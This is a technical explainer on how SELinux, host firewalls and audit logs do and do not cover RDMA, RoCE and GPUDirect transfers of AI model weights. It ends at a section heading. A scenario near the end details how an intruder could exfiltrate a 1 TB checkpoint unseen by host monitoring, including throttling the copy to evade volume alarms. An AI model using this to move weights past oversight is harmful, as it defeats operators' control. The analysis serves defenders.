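# Mandatory access control and kernel-bypass transfers over RDMA, GPUDirect and accelerator links

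## What is mandatory access control, and what does kernel bypass skip?

Mandatory access control (MAC) controls which files, network connections and devices each program on a computer may use. An administrator writes the rules, the operating system enforces them, and neither users nor their programs can change them. Every process and object has a security label, and the system compares labels when a process requests access. By contrast, the owner of a Unix file can change its ordinary permissions.

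The comparison takes place in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system that manages programs' access to hardware. Large computing clusters move much of their data by kernel bypass, in which a program or device sends and receives data without a system call (a request to the kernel) for each transfer. One form is remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA extends this to the memory of graphics processors. Transfers over links such as NVLink, which connect accelerators directly, are another form of kernel bypass.

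In a cluster that trains or serves an AI model, the most valuable data on this route are the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. How well MAC can protect them depends on which steps of a transfer still pass through the kernel.

### How a label check works

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is an implementation of MAC for Linux. In the example that Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* uses, the Apache web server runs with the label httpd_t. Web pages under /var/www/html/ have the label httpd_sys_content_t, and a database's files under /data/mysql/ have the label mysqld_db_t. (A full SELinux label has four fields, but most rules use only this one, the type.) A new file takes its type from the directory that holds it, as Red Hat's *Types* shows. In the syntax that Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* sets out, a simplified rule for the web server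 would be:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;`

Processes labelled httpd_t may read files labelled httpd_sys_content_t. Where no rule allows an access, SELinux denies it.

SELinux connects to the kernel through the Linux Security Modules framework. The framework grew out of the US National Security Agency's presentation of SELinux in March 2001, after which Linus Torvalds described a general framework he would consider for the mainstream kernel. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes how the framework adds security fields to the kernel's data structures to hold labels, and inserts calls to hook functions "at critical points in the kernel code". A hook is a call the kernel makes to the security module before carrying out an operation. The module returns zero to permit the operation or an error to refuse it.

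When Apache opens a web page, it makes a system call, and the processor switches to kernel code. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions first, and if they don't allow the access, it denies the request without consulting SELinux. Otherwise it calls a hook named inode_permission. SELinux then reads the labels of the process and the file from their security fields and looks for a rule that allows the access, starting with a cache of recent decisions. Here it finds one, and the open succeeds. If an intruder takes over Apache and tries to open the database files, the same code finds no rule that lets httpd_t (Apache) access mysqld_db_t (the database files), so it denies the request and writes an entry in the audit log. This is how SELinux behaves in enforcing mode. In permissive mode it logs the denial but lets the access through.

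Another hook, file_permission, runs at each later read or write of the open file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* explains that this hook lets a module recheck permission at the time of use, for instance because the policy has changed since the file was opened.

An administrator could protect model weights in the same way, with a label for the weight files and a rule that lets only the serving program read them. Once that program has read a file, the copy in its memory has no label of its own, so later checks use the process's label. When the process tries to write to another file or send through a network socket, a hook compares labels again, and the policy can refuse. MAC can keep the weights from leaving the process only if it checks every exit.

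### The condition MAC depends on

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, stated this condition. It describes a "reference monitor", which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. The mechanism that implements it must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Security engineers call the second requirement "complete mediation" or "full mediation".

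Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The design still failed if the operating system itself was counted as the checker, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

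Anderson defined the checking mechanism as a combination of hardware and software, and expected general-purpose systems to need hardware for efficiency. Moving a check from the kernel to an RDMA network card therefore does not by itself violate the condition. But the card becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements for tamper resistance and testability. A card that reliably checks something other than the administrator's policy still does not satisfy the condition.

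Ordinary Linux already loosens full mediation when a program maps a file into its own memory. The kernel calls a hook when the program creates the mapping, but the program then reads the file with plain memory instructions, without a system call or the file_permission hook. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a security module that needs to recheck such files must arrange this separately. Between checks, the processor's memory hardware enforces the kernel's earlier decision. RDMA applies the same idea to memory access by a device and by a party on another machine.

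### Sending through a socket

A program that sends data over TCP, the usual internet transport, first creates a socket and connects it to an address. Hooks cover both steps. The program then makes a system call for each message. Before transmitting the message, the kernel calls the hook socket_sendmsg, where SELinux can refuse the message. The source code comment for this hook, as reproduced on codebrowser.dev, is "Check permission before transmitting a message to another socket".

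If it does not, the kernel copies the message from the program's memory into memory the card can reach, splits it into packets and prepares their headers. *CoRD*, by Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues, describes these steps. The packets pass through Netfilter, the kernel's packet filter, where a host firewall can drop them by address or port. Then the driver triggers the card.

The receiving kernel does similar work in reverse. Netfilter can filter incoming packets, and another hook, sock_rcv_skb, checks each packet as soon as the kernel has matched it to a socket, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A third hook runs when the program collects the message. Every message therefore passes through kernel code at both ends, where the kernel has access to the process, the socket and the packet.

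### Writing through RDMA

RDMA replaces the socket with a queue pair (QP), which consists of a send queue and a receive queue in the network card and forms one end of a connection. Packets address each QP by its queue pair number.

Before the card can access a program's memory, the program must register a range of it, called a memory region. Registration pins the memory so that the operating system cannot move it or swap it to disk while the card may be using it. It also sets whether others may write to the region or only read it. The program receives two numbers, a local key for its own requests and a remote key, or rkey, which a remote party must present to use the region. A protection domain groups queue pairs with the memory regions they may use. A memory window restricts access further, to a single queue pair.

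InfiniBand, the dedicated network for which much of this design originated, adds the partition key (PKey), a 16-bit number in each packet that identifies the packet's partition. A partition is a set of endpoints that may exchange traffic, much like a virtual LAN on Ethernet. The PKey and the rkey are plain numbers that the card compares with numbers in its tables, not cryptographic keys.

To write into another machine's memory, a program goes through the following steps.

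| Step | What happens | Enters the kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the device | The program opens the card's device file, and the kernel maps some of the card's control registers into the program's memory | Yes |
| Register memory | The kernel pins the range and the program receives the local key and the rkey | Yes |
| Create a queue pair | The kernel driver sets up the queues within a protection domain | Yes |
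| Connect the queue pair | The two programs exchange queue pair numbers, memory addresses and rkeys; each then enters the peer's details and a partition key in its own queue pair | Yes |
| Post the write | The program places a request in the send queue and triggers the card through the mapped registers | No |
| Move the data | The local card reads the data straight from memory and sends it; the remote card writes it straight into memory | No, on either machine |
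| Confirm completion | The program polls the card's completion queue | No |

The setup steps make up the control path, and the steps after them make up the data path. In the standard programming library, ibverbs, control operations reach the kernel through the ioctl system call. Planeta and colleagues point out that the operating system can intercept them there and apply a security policy. One security hook specific to this stage checks whether a process may use a given partition key when it modifies a queue pair. The data-path calls for sending, receiving and polling go to a driver inside the program, which communicates with the card. If a program requests an interrupt instead of polling, the kernel runs, but only to report a transfer that has already taken place.

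RDMA offers two kinds of operation on this path. In a two-sided operation, one program posts a send and the other must already have posted a receive with a buffer for the data. Neither kernel takes part. In a one-sided operation, only the initiator acts. It names an address in the other machine's memory and reads, writes or atomically updates the data there. The program that owns the memory need not be running at that moment.

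MAC rules apply to processes that request something, so they fit badly with one-sided reads. When a remote machine reads weights out of a registered region, no process on the machine that holds the weights requests anything, so the kernel there has no local system call at which to run a MAC hook.

### The packet on the wire

Datacentres often carry RDMA over ordinary Ethernet using the RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) protocol. Version 2 places InfiniBand's transport headers inside a UDP/IP packet. Any firewall, switch or card that enforces rules on this traffic has to work from the fields shown below for an RDMA write.

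| Part of the packet | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Ethernet header | Hardware addresses of source and destination |
| IP header | IP addresses of source and destination |
| UDP header | Port numbers; destination port 4791 marks RoCE v2 |
| Base transport header | Operation code, partition key (16 bits), destination queue pair number (24 bits), packet sequence number (24 bits) |
| RDMA header | Memory address (64 bits), rkey (32 bits), length of the transfer (32 bits) |
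| Payload | The data |
| Checksums | RDMA's own 32-bit checksum, then Ethernet's |

A large write spans many packets, and only the first has the RDMA header, so a filter that matches on rkeys or memory addresses must store those values and apply them to the packets that follow. On an ordinary reliable connection, each packet includes the destination's queue pair number but not the sender's. It also has no field for the sending process, its user or its SELinux label. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, notes that the packet's contents all travel in plain text.

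The receiving card processes the headers in order. In *RoCE BALBOA*, an open RoCE implementation on programmable chips (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025), the card strips the IP and UDP headers, extracts the operation code, queue pair number and sequence number, and compares the sequence number with the one it expects next on that connection. It then turns the RDMA header into a command to move data to or from memory. Xing and colleagues list the checks for a valid request: the queue pair must exist, the rkey must match a valid memory region, and the address must lie inside that region. If a request fails, the card drops it without notifying the application whose memory the request targeted.

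The card checks that every request contains the right numbers, several of which an attacker can guess on some cards. It does not check the identity that an administrator has assigned to the process, as SELinux does. A process that cannot open the device or create a queue pair never reaches the data path. Heer and colleagues' claim that bypassing the operating system means bypassing all its access control is therefore accurate for the data path but too strong for RDMA as a whole.

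### Why clusters accept the bypass

Latency on an RDMA network can be as low as one microsecond, so a system call, a switch between program and kernel, and a pass through the kernel's network code each add a noticeable delay. Copying matters more for large messages, and RDMA avoids it by letting the card read the program's memory directly. The card also takes over work from the processor, such as splitting messages into packets and resending lost ones. Planeta and colleagues treat kernel bypass, copy avoidance and offloading to the card as separate techniques that RDMA combines, and argue that kernel bypass is the one most applications could do without. If they are right, much of RDMA's speed does not depend on removing the kernel's checks.

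Training a large model makes heavy use of these transfers. Hundreds or thousands of accelerators must keep exchanging parameters, gradients (the corrections that training computes for the parameters) and intermediate results. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this communication took a significant share of training time and in some settings became the main bottleneck. An operator who has paid for the accelerators therefore has a strong reason to keep anything slow, including security checks, off the communication path.

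This division of labour is older than these clusters. U-Net, a 1995 design from Cornell University, gave programs direct but protected access to a network interface. In 1997, Compaq, Intel and Microsoft turned a similar approach into an industry specification, the Virtual Interface Architecture, which InfiniBand drew on. Arrakis, a research operating system from 2014, extended the principle to the whole operating system. Its applications used virtual network and storage devices directly, while the kernel set up access and limits and took no part in most transfers. The Arrakis paper is subtitled "The Operating System is the Control Plane", where "control plane" means the control path.

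### Permission at setup and permission on each transfer

With a socket, the kernel can check permission on each message. With RDMA, it checks permission once, when the program sets up the connection and registers the memory, and the card then applies that permission for as long as it lasts. Setup checks can be strict. An administrator can deny every process except the serving program access to the device, and a process that fails the check cannot reach the card's queues.

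A setup check cannot account for anything that happens later. If the policy changes, or if someone discovers that the serving program has been compromised, open connections keep working until the kernel shuts them down. The grant also covers a range of addresses, whatever they contain. A program can register a buffer for gradients and later load weights into it, and neither the kernel nor the card can distinguish the two.

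This gap matters more when transfers are fast. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, occupy 140 gigabytes. A network card running at 100 gigabits per second can send them in about eleven seconds, and faster cards are in use. A single approval at setup is enough for the entire model to leave, and none of the packets would pass through the kernel's hooks or firewall.

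To apply a rule to each transfer, an operator needs an enforcement point on the data path, which can be the network card, a switch, or a kernel put back on that path. The operator must also translate the rule into something this point can check, because the labels stay in the kernel. Without an enforcement point, protection depends on the setup checks and on how sparingly the administrator grants access to devices, queue pairs and registered memory.

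## What can SELinux, host firewalls and audit logs still see?

SELinux can control which processes may use which InfiniBand partitions, but this support does not extend to RoCE. Because the kernel takes no part in RDMA transfers, SELinux checks access at setup, not during transfers. Until 2017, SELinux had almost no control over RDMA. Linux had no fine-grained way to control access to an InfiniBand network when Daniel Jurgens, an engineer at the network-card maker Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), posted a first set of patches in April 2016. Paul Moore (2017), an SELinux maintainer, merged the finished version into SELinux's development branch in May 2017.

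### Labels for partitions and ports

On each InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager assigns every port to one or more partitions and gives the port a subnet prefix, a number that identifies the network. The cards enforce the partitions. According to slides from an OpenFabrics Alliance (2016) workshop, a program must bind each queue pair to a single partition before using it, and the card lets that queue pair exchange only packets with that partition's PKey.

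Partition membership applies to a port rather than to individual processes, so without a further check, any process that can open the RDMA card can use any partition the port belongs to. For example, a monitoring agent on a training server could set up a queue pair in the partition that carries model weights.

*SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* (Jurgens, 2017) describes the further check. A policy can label a PKey, or a range of PKeys, on a given subnet, and a process needs the "access" permission to use it. A policy can also label an InfiniBand port by its device name and port number, and a process needs the "manage_subnet" permission on that port to send the messages that configure the network. Without this restriction, an intruder could rearrange the partitions and get around the PKey labels.

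The kernel file that contains the check is Mellanox's *drivers/infiniband/core/security.c* (2016). For an ordinary queue pair, the check works like this:

1. The program creates a queue pair, and the kernel attaches a security context to it with the label of the process.
2. The program asks the kernel to configure the queue pair, and supplies a port and a position in that port's table of PKeys.
3. The kernel looks up the PKey and the subnet prefix in its cached copy of the port's settings, and calls a hook named ib_pkey_access.
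4. SELinux finds the label for that PKey on that subnet, and looks for a rule that gives the process's type "access" to it.
5. If SELinux finds a rule, the kernel passes the request to the card's driver. If not, the request fails, and the queue pair cannot use that partition.

The kernel repeats these steps if the program later changes the port, the PKey or the alternate path (a backup route for the connection). Other changes to the queue pair do not trigger the check.

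After setup, the card still compares PKeys on every packet. A PKey is a 16-bit number that the process could not choose freely, so the administrator's decision also applies on the data path. Each kernel checks only its own processes, so both machines need a suitable policy.

### A rule for one partition

During the review in September 2016, Jurgens gave an example of a policy in a draft syntax. With the keyword from SELinux's *Infiniband Statements* and the object class from the final patches, a simplified version is:

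```
ibpkeycon fe80:: 0xFFFF system_u:object_r:default_pkey_t
allow sysadm_t default_pkey_t:infiniband_pkey access;
```

The first line assigns the type default_pkey_t to partition key FFFF on the subnet with prefix fe80. FFFF is the key of the default partition, which every InfiniBand network has. The second line allows processes of type sysadm_t, the type for system administrators, to access partition keys of type default_pkey_t.

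An administrator could protect weights by moving their transfers to a separate partition, giving its PKey a new type, and allowing only the serving program's type to access it. The monitoring agent could keep using RDMA in the default partition. If the agent tried to configure a queue pair for the weights partition, SELinux would deny access and write the PKey and subnet prefix to the audit log.

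The administrator has to write these rules, because a distribution's default policy cannot list each site's partitions in advance. In the patch that adds the hook, Jurgens (2017) assigns SELinux's existing "unlabeled" type to any PKey that the policy does not list. Moore (2017), in *RFE: backport SELinux/InfiniBand policy*, requested the matching default policy for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, and Red Hat released it in April 2018. This policy lets system administrators and staff users access the default PKey and all unlabeled ones. A new partition for weights would therefore stay open to those users until someone labelled it.

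### Withdrawing permission from an open connection

An RDMA connection stays open after a policy change unless the kernel shuts it down. With Jurgens's patches, the kernel keeps a list of the queue pairs that use each PKey on each port, so that it can shut down connections when the policy for partition labels changes.

When the policy changes, SELinux notifies the RDMA code, which rechecks every queue pair. The kernel puts any queue pair that has lost permission into an error state, which stops it from transferring data, and sends the program a fatal error event. The RDMA code runs the same check if the subnet manager changes a port's PKeys or subnet prefix.

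An administrator who discovers that the serving program is compromised can therefore remove its "access" rule and cut its InfiniBand connections in that partition, without first finding and killing every process. However, the kernel rechecks only the permission to use the partition. If the administrator instead removes the program's permission to read the weight files, SELinux can refuse its next read, but the copy already in memory stays there and the queue pair that can send it stays open.

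Management messages do pass through the kernel, which can check them in transit. The kernel stores the result of the "manage_subnet" check and updates it when the policy changes, so it doesn't have to call the security module for every packet.

### What a partition label cannot express

A partition label identifies a group of endpoints, regardless of what data they exchange. If the serving program is allowed to read the weight files and use the partition that connects the serving machines, it can send the weights to any machine in that partition that will accept them. SELinux cannot distinguish this from sending users' prompts. The control works best when every member of a partition is entitled to all the data sent within it. A partition that spans a whole cluster gives little protection.

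SELinux also does not check which memory a program makes available to remote machines. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for limiting how many RDMA resources each tenant uses, lists the RDMA hooks in the standard kernel. The hooks cover PKey access, subnet management, and the creation and removal of security contexts. None of them authorises individual memory registrations, so a policy cannot let a process register a buffer but stop it from giving remote machines read access.

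SELinux can affect registration indirectly. Linux limits how much memory an ordinary process may lock in place, and RDMA registration counts towards that limit. To exceed it, a process needs the ipc_lock privilege, which SELinux can withhold. Moore had to grant this privilege in the policy for the SELinux test suite before the PKey test would pass. A low limit would stop a process from registering a terabyte at once, but the process could still register one gigabyte and repeatedly fill it with part of the weights for the other machine to read. Operators of RDMA clusters also often remove the limit because legitimate programs register large buffers.

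Jurgens's check covers programs that reach the card through verbs, the standard RDMA interface. Dalessandro (2018) pointed out in *SELinux Support in HFI1 and PSM2* that the check did not cover PSM, the communication library Intel preferred for its own high-speed network cards. One of PSM's two ways of sending data bypassed the kernel completely.

Intel planned to use a "job key", a number that the kernel assigned and the card already checked. The kernel would store the position of the permitted PKey in the job key, and the card would compare job keys as packets arrived. PSM would keep its kernel bypass, and programs would need no changes. Dalessandro said the work was still under development and asked whether PKeys were the best or only basis for access control.

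### Why the check does not apply to RoCE

The labels do not work on Ethernet, even though each RoCE packet has a PKey field. In the review of Jurgens's third version (2016), kernel developer Or Gerlitz observed that little or nothing in it applied to RoCE ports. Gunthorpe added in the same discussion that no switch inspects the PKey field on the older version of RoCE.

The first merged version also ran the PKey check on RDMA links other than InfiniBand, which broke iWARP (RDMA over TCP). The kernel's PKey query failed on iWARP, so the kernel could not configure the queue pair. Jurgens fixed this in *IB/core: Only enforce security for InfiniBand* by skipping enforcement on every link that is not InfiniBand. The commit message begins with "For now", since no security mechanism existed for the other types.

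The kernel still works this way in a copy of the source from May 2026. When a program creates a queue pair, the kernel looks for a port on the card that uses the InfiniBand protocol, which Linux classifies separately from RoCE. If it finds none, it creates no security context for the queue pair, and the later check runs only on queue pairs that have one. SELinux therefore never checks a PKey on a card with only Ethernet ports.

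Cards with one InfiniBand port and one Ethernet port are an exception. The kernel creates the security context for the whole card, and the function that configures queue pairs does not test the port type again, so a queue pair on the Ethernet port can also go through the check. This results from how the code stores its data, and an administrator should not rely on it to protect RoCE traffic.

### Gunthorpe's question

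Jason Gunthorpe, a kernel developer then at Obsidian Research, raised the problem in August 2016, before the merge. Gunthorpe asked whether other parts of the kernel usually added SELinux support in this piecemeal way, and whether the partition label should cover more kinds of RDMA. Jurgens replied that a label has to refer to something that identifies a particular instance, as a subnet prefix and PKey do, and asked what more general thing they could label to control access to both partitions and VLANs (the virtual networks that divide an Ethernet network).

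Gunthorpe (2016) suggested an IP prefix or a VLAN number, and wanted at least a plan for covering the whole RDMA subsystem. The developers then considered several objects to which a label could apply:

| Object | Advantage | Objection in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The card as a whole | Works for every kind of RDMA | Users with different permissions need to share a card while staying in separate partitions |
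| Card and port, with a PKey or VLAN number | Covers InfiniBand and Ethernet | Card names differ between machines, so each machine could need its own policy |
| GID, the network address a queue pair uses | Selects the VLAN on RoCE | One GID can serve several InfiniBand partitions, and each machine needs its own policy |
| Subnet prefix and PKey | One policy works on every machine in the network | Covers only InfiniBand |

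Weiny (2016), an Intel engineer, agreed with Jurgens that the subnet prefix was the safer choice on InfiniBand, but did not know how the idea would apply to RoCE or iWARP. When Moore asked whether any RDMA object was independent of the network type, Jurgens answered that none could provide this kind of control, but that controlling access to InfiniBand partitions was worthwhile regardless of what was done for Ethernet.

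Both developers raised reasonable concerns. A PKey and a VLAN number come from different tables, and a label that covered both would have been harder to use. But Gunthorpe also feared that SELinux would get one series of patches and then stay incomplete, as had happened with earlier work to isolate RDMA between containers. He was right about RoCE. The list of hooks in Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper includes no new ones for RoCE, so a cluster that runs RDMA over Ethernet has to rely on cruder controls.

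### Device files and object counts

A program reaches an RDMA card through a device file such as /dev/infiniband/uverbs0. SELinux labels device files as it labels other files, and checks them when a program opens them. With made-up names for the types, a rule could be:

`allow serving_t rdma_device_t:chr_file { open read write map ioctl };`

An SELinux rule can allow processes of type serving_t to open the card's device file, map its control registers and send it setup requests. If no other type has such a rule, a web server, log collector or user's script cannot use RDMA through that file. This restriction works the same way for InfiniBand and RoCE, and it is the most useful SELinux control on a RoCE machine.

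An SELinux rule that lets a program use the device file also does not limit which machines the program connects to or what memory it registers. Jurgens rejected this kind of rule as a way to separate users who share a card for that reason. SELinux can restrict a process to certain ioctl commands, but the current RDMA interface sends its setup operations through one command number and identifies the operation in an attached data structure, so a rule about command numbers cannot allow a program to create queue pairs while stopping it from registering memory. According to Wang and colleagues, blocking individual RDMA requests at this point would require a custom security module.

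The kernel can also limit RDMA use through the rdma cgroup. A cgroup, or control group, is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and caps. Wang and colleagues describe two caps for each card: hca_handle limits how many times the group may open the card, and hca_object limits how many objects the group may create. Queue pairs, memory regions, completion queues and protection domains all count toward the same hca_object cap.

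An administrator could set the caps to zero for a container that doesn't need RDMA. For a program that does need it, the caps guard against overuse more than data theft, because a memory region counts as one object whether it holds a kilobyte or a terabyte. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal, still under review, to also count the bytes of registered memory. That would reveal an unusually large registration, though a program could still avoid detection by reusing a small buffer.

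### Why host firewalls and packet capture miss the transfer

The Linux firewall tool iptables and Open vSwitch, a software switch that connects virtual machines and containers, normally apply their rules to packets that pass through the kernel. RDMA's data path bypasses these rules, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *JANUS*, their paper on a system for filtering RDMA traffic on the network card. RoCE traffic can therefore flow through a machine even when an iptables rule is set to drop UDP packets to port 4791, the port for RoCE v2.

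In the 2016 discussion, Gunthorpe said that Linux's networking developers oppose offloading to the card on principle, so the RDMA code never became well integrated with the ordinary network code, even where both use the same physical port. SELinux's protections for Ethernet traffic do not apply to RDMA, because the card handles the packets itself. Linux also has a software version of RoCE, whose packets do pass through the kernel. It is useful for testing, but Gunthorpe said that nobody used it for serious work.

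Even if the firewall could see the packets, traditional rules could not separate reads from writes. These rules match five fields: the two IP addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. Reads and writes on the same connection have the same five fields and differ in the operation code, which is further inside the packet. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to let a remote machine read some memory but not write to it. A traditional rule would have to block both or allow both.

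Packet capture misses the data path for the same reason as the firewall. Tools such as tcpdump normally receive copies of packets from the kernel's network code. NVIDIA's *Features Overview and Configuration*, part of its network driver documentation, lists a separate "Offloaded Traffic Sniffer" feature for capturing this traffic. An investigator has to enable such a feature before the transfer, and the capture has to keep up with the card. At 400 gigabits per second, full packets of 4,096 bytes arrive about 12 million times a second.

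Two programs often set up an RDMA transfer by exchanging their queue pair numbers and rkeys over an ordinary TCP connection. A firewall can see this connection, and blocking it stops programs that depend on it. An intruder who controls both ends can exchange the same few numbers another way, such as through a shared file.

### What the audit log records about setup

SELinux writes a record to the Linux audit log when it denies an access, but normally not when it allows one. To record permitted accesses, an administrator has to add an "auditallow" rule. With such a rule on PKey access, SELinux would log every time a process configured a queue pair for the weights partition.

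The audit system can also record system calls that match a rule, such as every attempt to open a given file. Each record includes the process, its user and its SELinux label. These records are less useful for RDMA setup, because an ioctl record contains the command number and the address of the attached data, but not the data itself. The log can show that a process sent a request to the card's device file, but not whether the process created a queue pair or registered a terabyte of memory for others to read.

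A tracing program attached to the kernel's memory registration code can log the length of each region and whether remote machines may read or write it. The "rdma" command-line tool can list current queue pairs and memory regions, along with the processes that own them, but it can't show those of a process that has already exited.

### Traces on the card and in the switches

The card counts what it sends and receives, and Linux reports these totals for each port. Many cards also count events such as incoming read requests or out-of-order packets. These counters include the kernel-bypass traffic that packet capture misses. However, a port total doesn't show which process transferred the data or whether the data was weights or gradients.

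Switches keep similar totals for their own ports, out of reach of an intruder who controls only the server. Many Ethernet switches can also copy the headers of a small sample of packets to a monitoring system. A sampled RoCE packet shows the two IP addresses and, if the copy is long enough, the operation code and destination queue pair. Bedrock, a system by Xing and colleagues, goes further and records RDMA activity in programmable switches. These records identify machines, so an investigator has to use the host's own logs to work out which process was responsible.

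### A 1 TB checkpoint leaves a server

Suppose an intruder has taken control of a serving program that has permission to read a one-terabyte checkpoint. The server has a 400-gigabit-per-second network card and enough memory to hold the whole file. The intruder also controls a second machine in the cluster.

The program opens the checkpoint and reads it into memory. SELinux checks the open and each read, and allows them because loading weights is the program's job. The program then opens the RDMA card, registers the memory for remote reading, and connects a queue pair to the second machine. Each step looks like normal work in a cluster where servers pass weights to one another.

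The second machine now sends read requests. A single RDMA message can carry at most two gigabytes, so reading the terabyte takes at least 466 requests. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the transfer takes about 20 seconds at full speed. The program on the server takes no part in the transfer.

The table applies when the administrator has set audit rules for the checkpoint, the card's device file and ioctl calls on that file, and collects counters from the card and the switches.

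| Tool | Before the transfer | During the 20 seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | Checks access to the checkpoint and the device file; on InfiniBand, also to the PKey. Logs nothing by default, because it allows everything | No check | Nothing to add |
| Audit log | The program opened the checkpoint and the card, and sent setup requests | No entry for the transfer | Entries for later setup requests that match the rules |
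| Host firewall and tcpdump | The TCP connection that carried the rkey, if the programs used one | No RDMA packets | The end of that TCP connection |
| rdma cgroup | A few more objects | No change | The count falls when the program releases them |
| List of RDMA objects | The program's queue pair and a region of 1 TB | The same entries | The entries disappear when the program exits |
| Card counters | Normal traffic | About 50 gigabytes sent per second | A total about 1 TB higher, with no process name |
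| Switch telemetry | Normal traffic | A nearly full link between two machines | Port totals and any sampled headers |

An investigator could combine these records. The audit log shows which process opened the checkpoint and the card, the card's counters show that a terabyte left soon afterwards, and sampled headers show where it went. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the terabyte was the checkpoint, but not proof, because none of the tools recorded the contents.

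The transfer is hard to stop in time. A monitoring system that reads the counters once a minute would record an average of about 133 gigabits per second, after the copy had finished. Even with a reading every second, software would have to recognise the transfer and cut the connection within 20 seconds. Removing the program's PKey permission would cut the connection on InfiniBand, but on RoCE the operator would have to kill the process or block the port.

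Recognising the transfer depends on the cluster's normal traffic. If servers usually write data to one another, several hundred large read requests would stand out, but the intruder could have the compromised program write the data instead. The intruder could also slow the copy to 4 gigabits per second, one per cent of the link's capacity. The copy would then take about 33 minutes, and the extra traffic could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

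A rule restricting the destination would be more reliable than an alarm based on volume. On InfiniBand, the serving program could not establish a working connection to the second machine if that machine were outside every partition SELinux lets the program use. On RoCE, SELinux can deny the program access to the card, but it cannot allow RDMA to one machine while blocking it to another.

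## How does a network card read GPU memory directly?

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects the devices inside a server. NVIDIA's driver first gives the GPU memory a range of addresses on the bus. The card then sends requests to those addresses, and the data moves between the two devices without passing through the server's main memory. As with other RDMA transfers, the kernel takes part only in the setup.

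Model weights sit in GPU memory while a model is training or serving users. With ordinary RDMA, a program must copy them into main memory before the network card can send them, and the receiver must copy them into its own GPU. GPUDirect RDMA skips both copies. *Understanding the Benefits of Hardware-Accelerated Communication in Model-Serving Applications* (Hanafy, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPUDirect RDMA cut total response time by 15 to 50 per cent compared with TCP, in tests with image models on a 25-gigabit network.

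Skipping the copies removes no SELinux check, but it does remove a copy that security software on the host could have examined.

### Which component grants permission at each step

Suppose a program sends a tensor (an array of numbers) of 8,192 by 8,192 weights to a GPU in another server. At two bytes per weight, that is 134 megabytes. The table shows the transfer using dma-buf, the newer of two methods for sharing GPU memory with a network card. Both servers perform the setup steps, because the receiving GPU's memory needs registration too.

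| Step | What grants permission | Where SELinux can compare labels |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate the tensor | NVIDIA's kernel driver | When the program opens the GPU's device file |
| Export it as a dma-buf | NVIDIA's kernel driver, which returns a file descriptor | Only if the program passes the descriptor to a process with another label |
| Register it with the card | The kernel's RDMA code and the card's driver | When the program opens the card's device file; no check on the memory itself |
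| Pin it and map it onto the bus | NVIDIA's kernel driver, when the card's driver asks | Nowhere |
| Connect a queue pair | The kernel's RDMA code | The PKey, on InfiniBand only |
| Transfer the data | The receiving card, which checks the rkey and address | Nowhere |

Pinning is the main difference from ordinary RDMA. Linux pins main memory with its own functions, but NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a manual for driver developers, explains that only NVIDIA's driver can pin GPU memory. The driver maps the tensor into a BAR (base address register) window, a range of bus addresses that other devices use to reach the GPU's memory. The mapped pages are typically 64 kilobytes each, so this tensor needs 2,048.

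The driver normally lets a process pin only GPU memory it owns. In an older method, which NVIDIA has deprecated but still supports, the caller instead presents two numbers called tokens. The driver checks nothing else, so NVIDIA randomises one token to stop attackers from guessing it. Neither method checks a security label. A serving program owns the GPU memory that holds its loaded weights, so it passes the ownership check even if an intruder controls it.

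The card's driver then stores the tensor's bus addresses in the card's translation table. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) notes that the program gets back a normal RDMA memory region, as if the tensor were in main memory. The rkey works as usual. However, the locked-memory limit no longer acts as an indirect control, because it does not count GPU memory registered through dma-buf.

To send the tensor, the first card reads it from the first GPU over PCIe and splits it into packets. The second card checks the rkey and the address range, looks up the bus addresses in its own table, and writes the data into the second GPU. At 400 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 2.7 milliseconds.

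### From nvidia-peermem to dma-buf

The older way to share GPU memory uses nvidia-peermem, a kernel module that connects NVIDIA's driver to the kernel's RDMA code. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the module needs a patched kernel or NVIDIA's own RDMA drivers, and someone with root privileges has to load it. On a server that supports only this method, an administrator can turn off GPUDirect RDMA by not loading the module.

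Linux's dma-buf is a general mechanism for sharing memory between device drivers. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* recommends it over nvidia-peermem. Ubuntu is deprecating nvidia-peermem from kernel 6.8, according to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths*, although dma-buf does not work with GPUs of the Volta generation or older. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, automatically detects and enables dma-buf, so leaving out nvidia-peermem no longer guarantees that GPUDirect RDMA is off.

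In one respect, dma-buf suits MAC better, because the exported memory has a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file. If a process passes the descriptor to a process with a different label, SELinux can check whether the second process may use it. This check depends on which process created the descriptor, not on what the memory contains. It also doesn't run when one process both exports and registers the tensor, as a serving program would. Still, dma-buf gives kernel developers a standard object to attach a label to if they want to label shared GPU memory.

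### Why GPU memory stays open after a transfer

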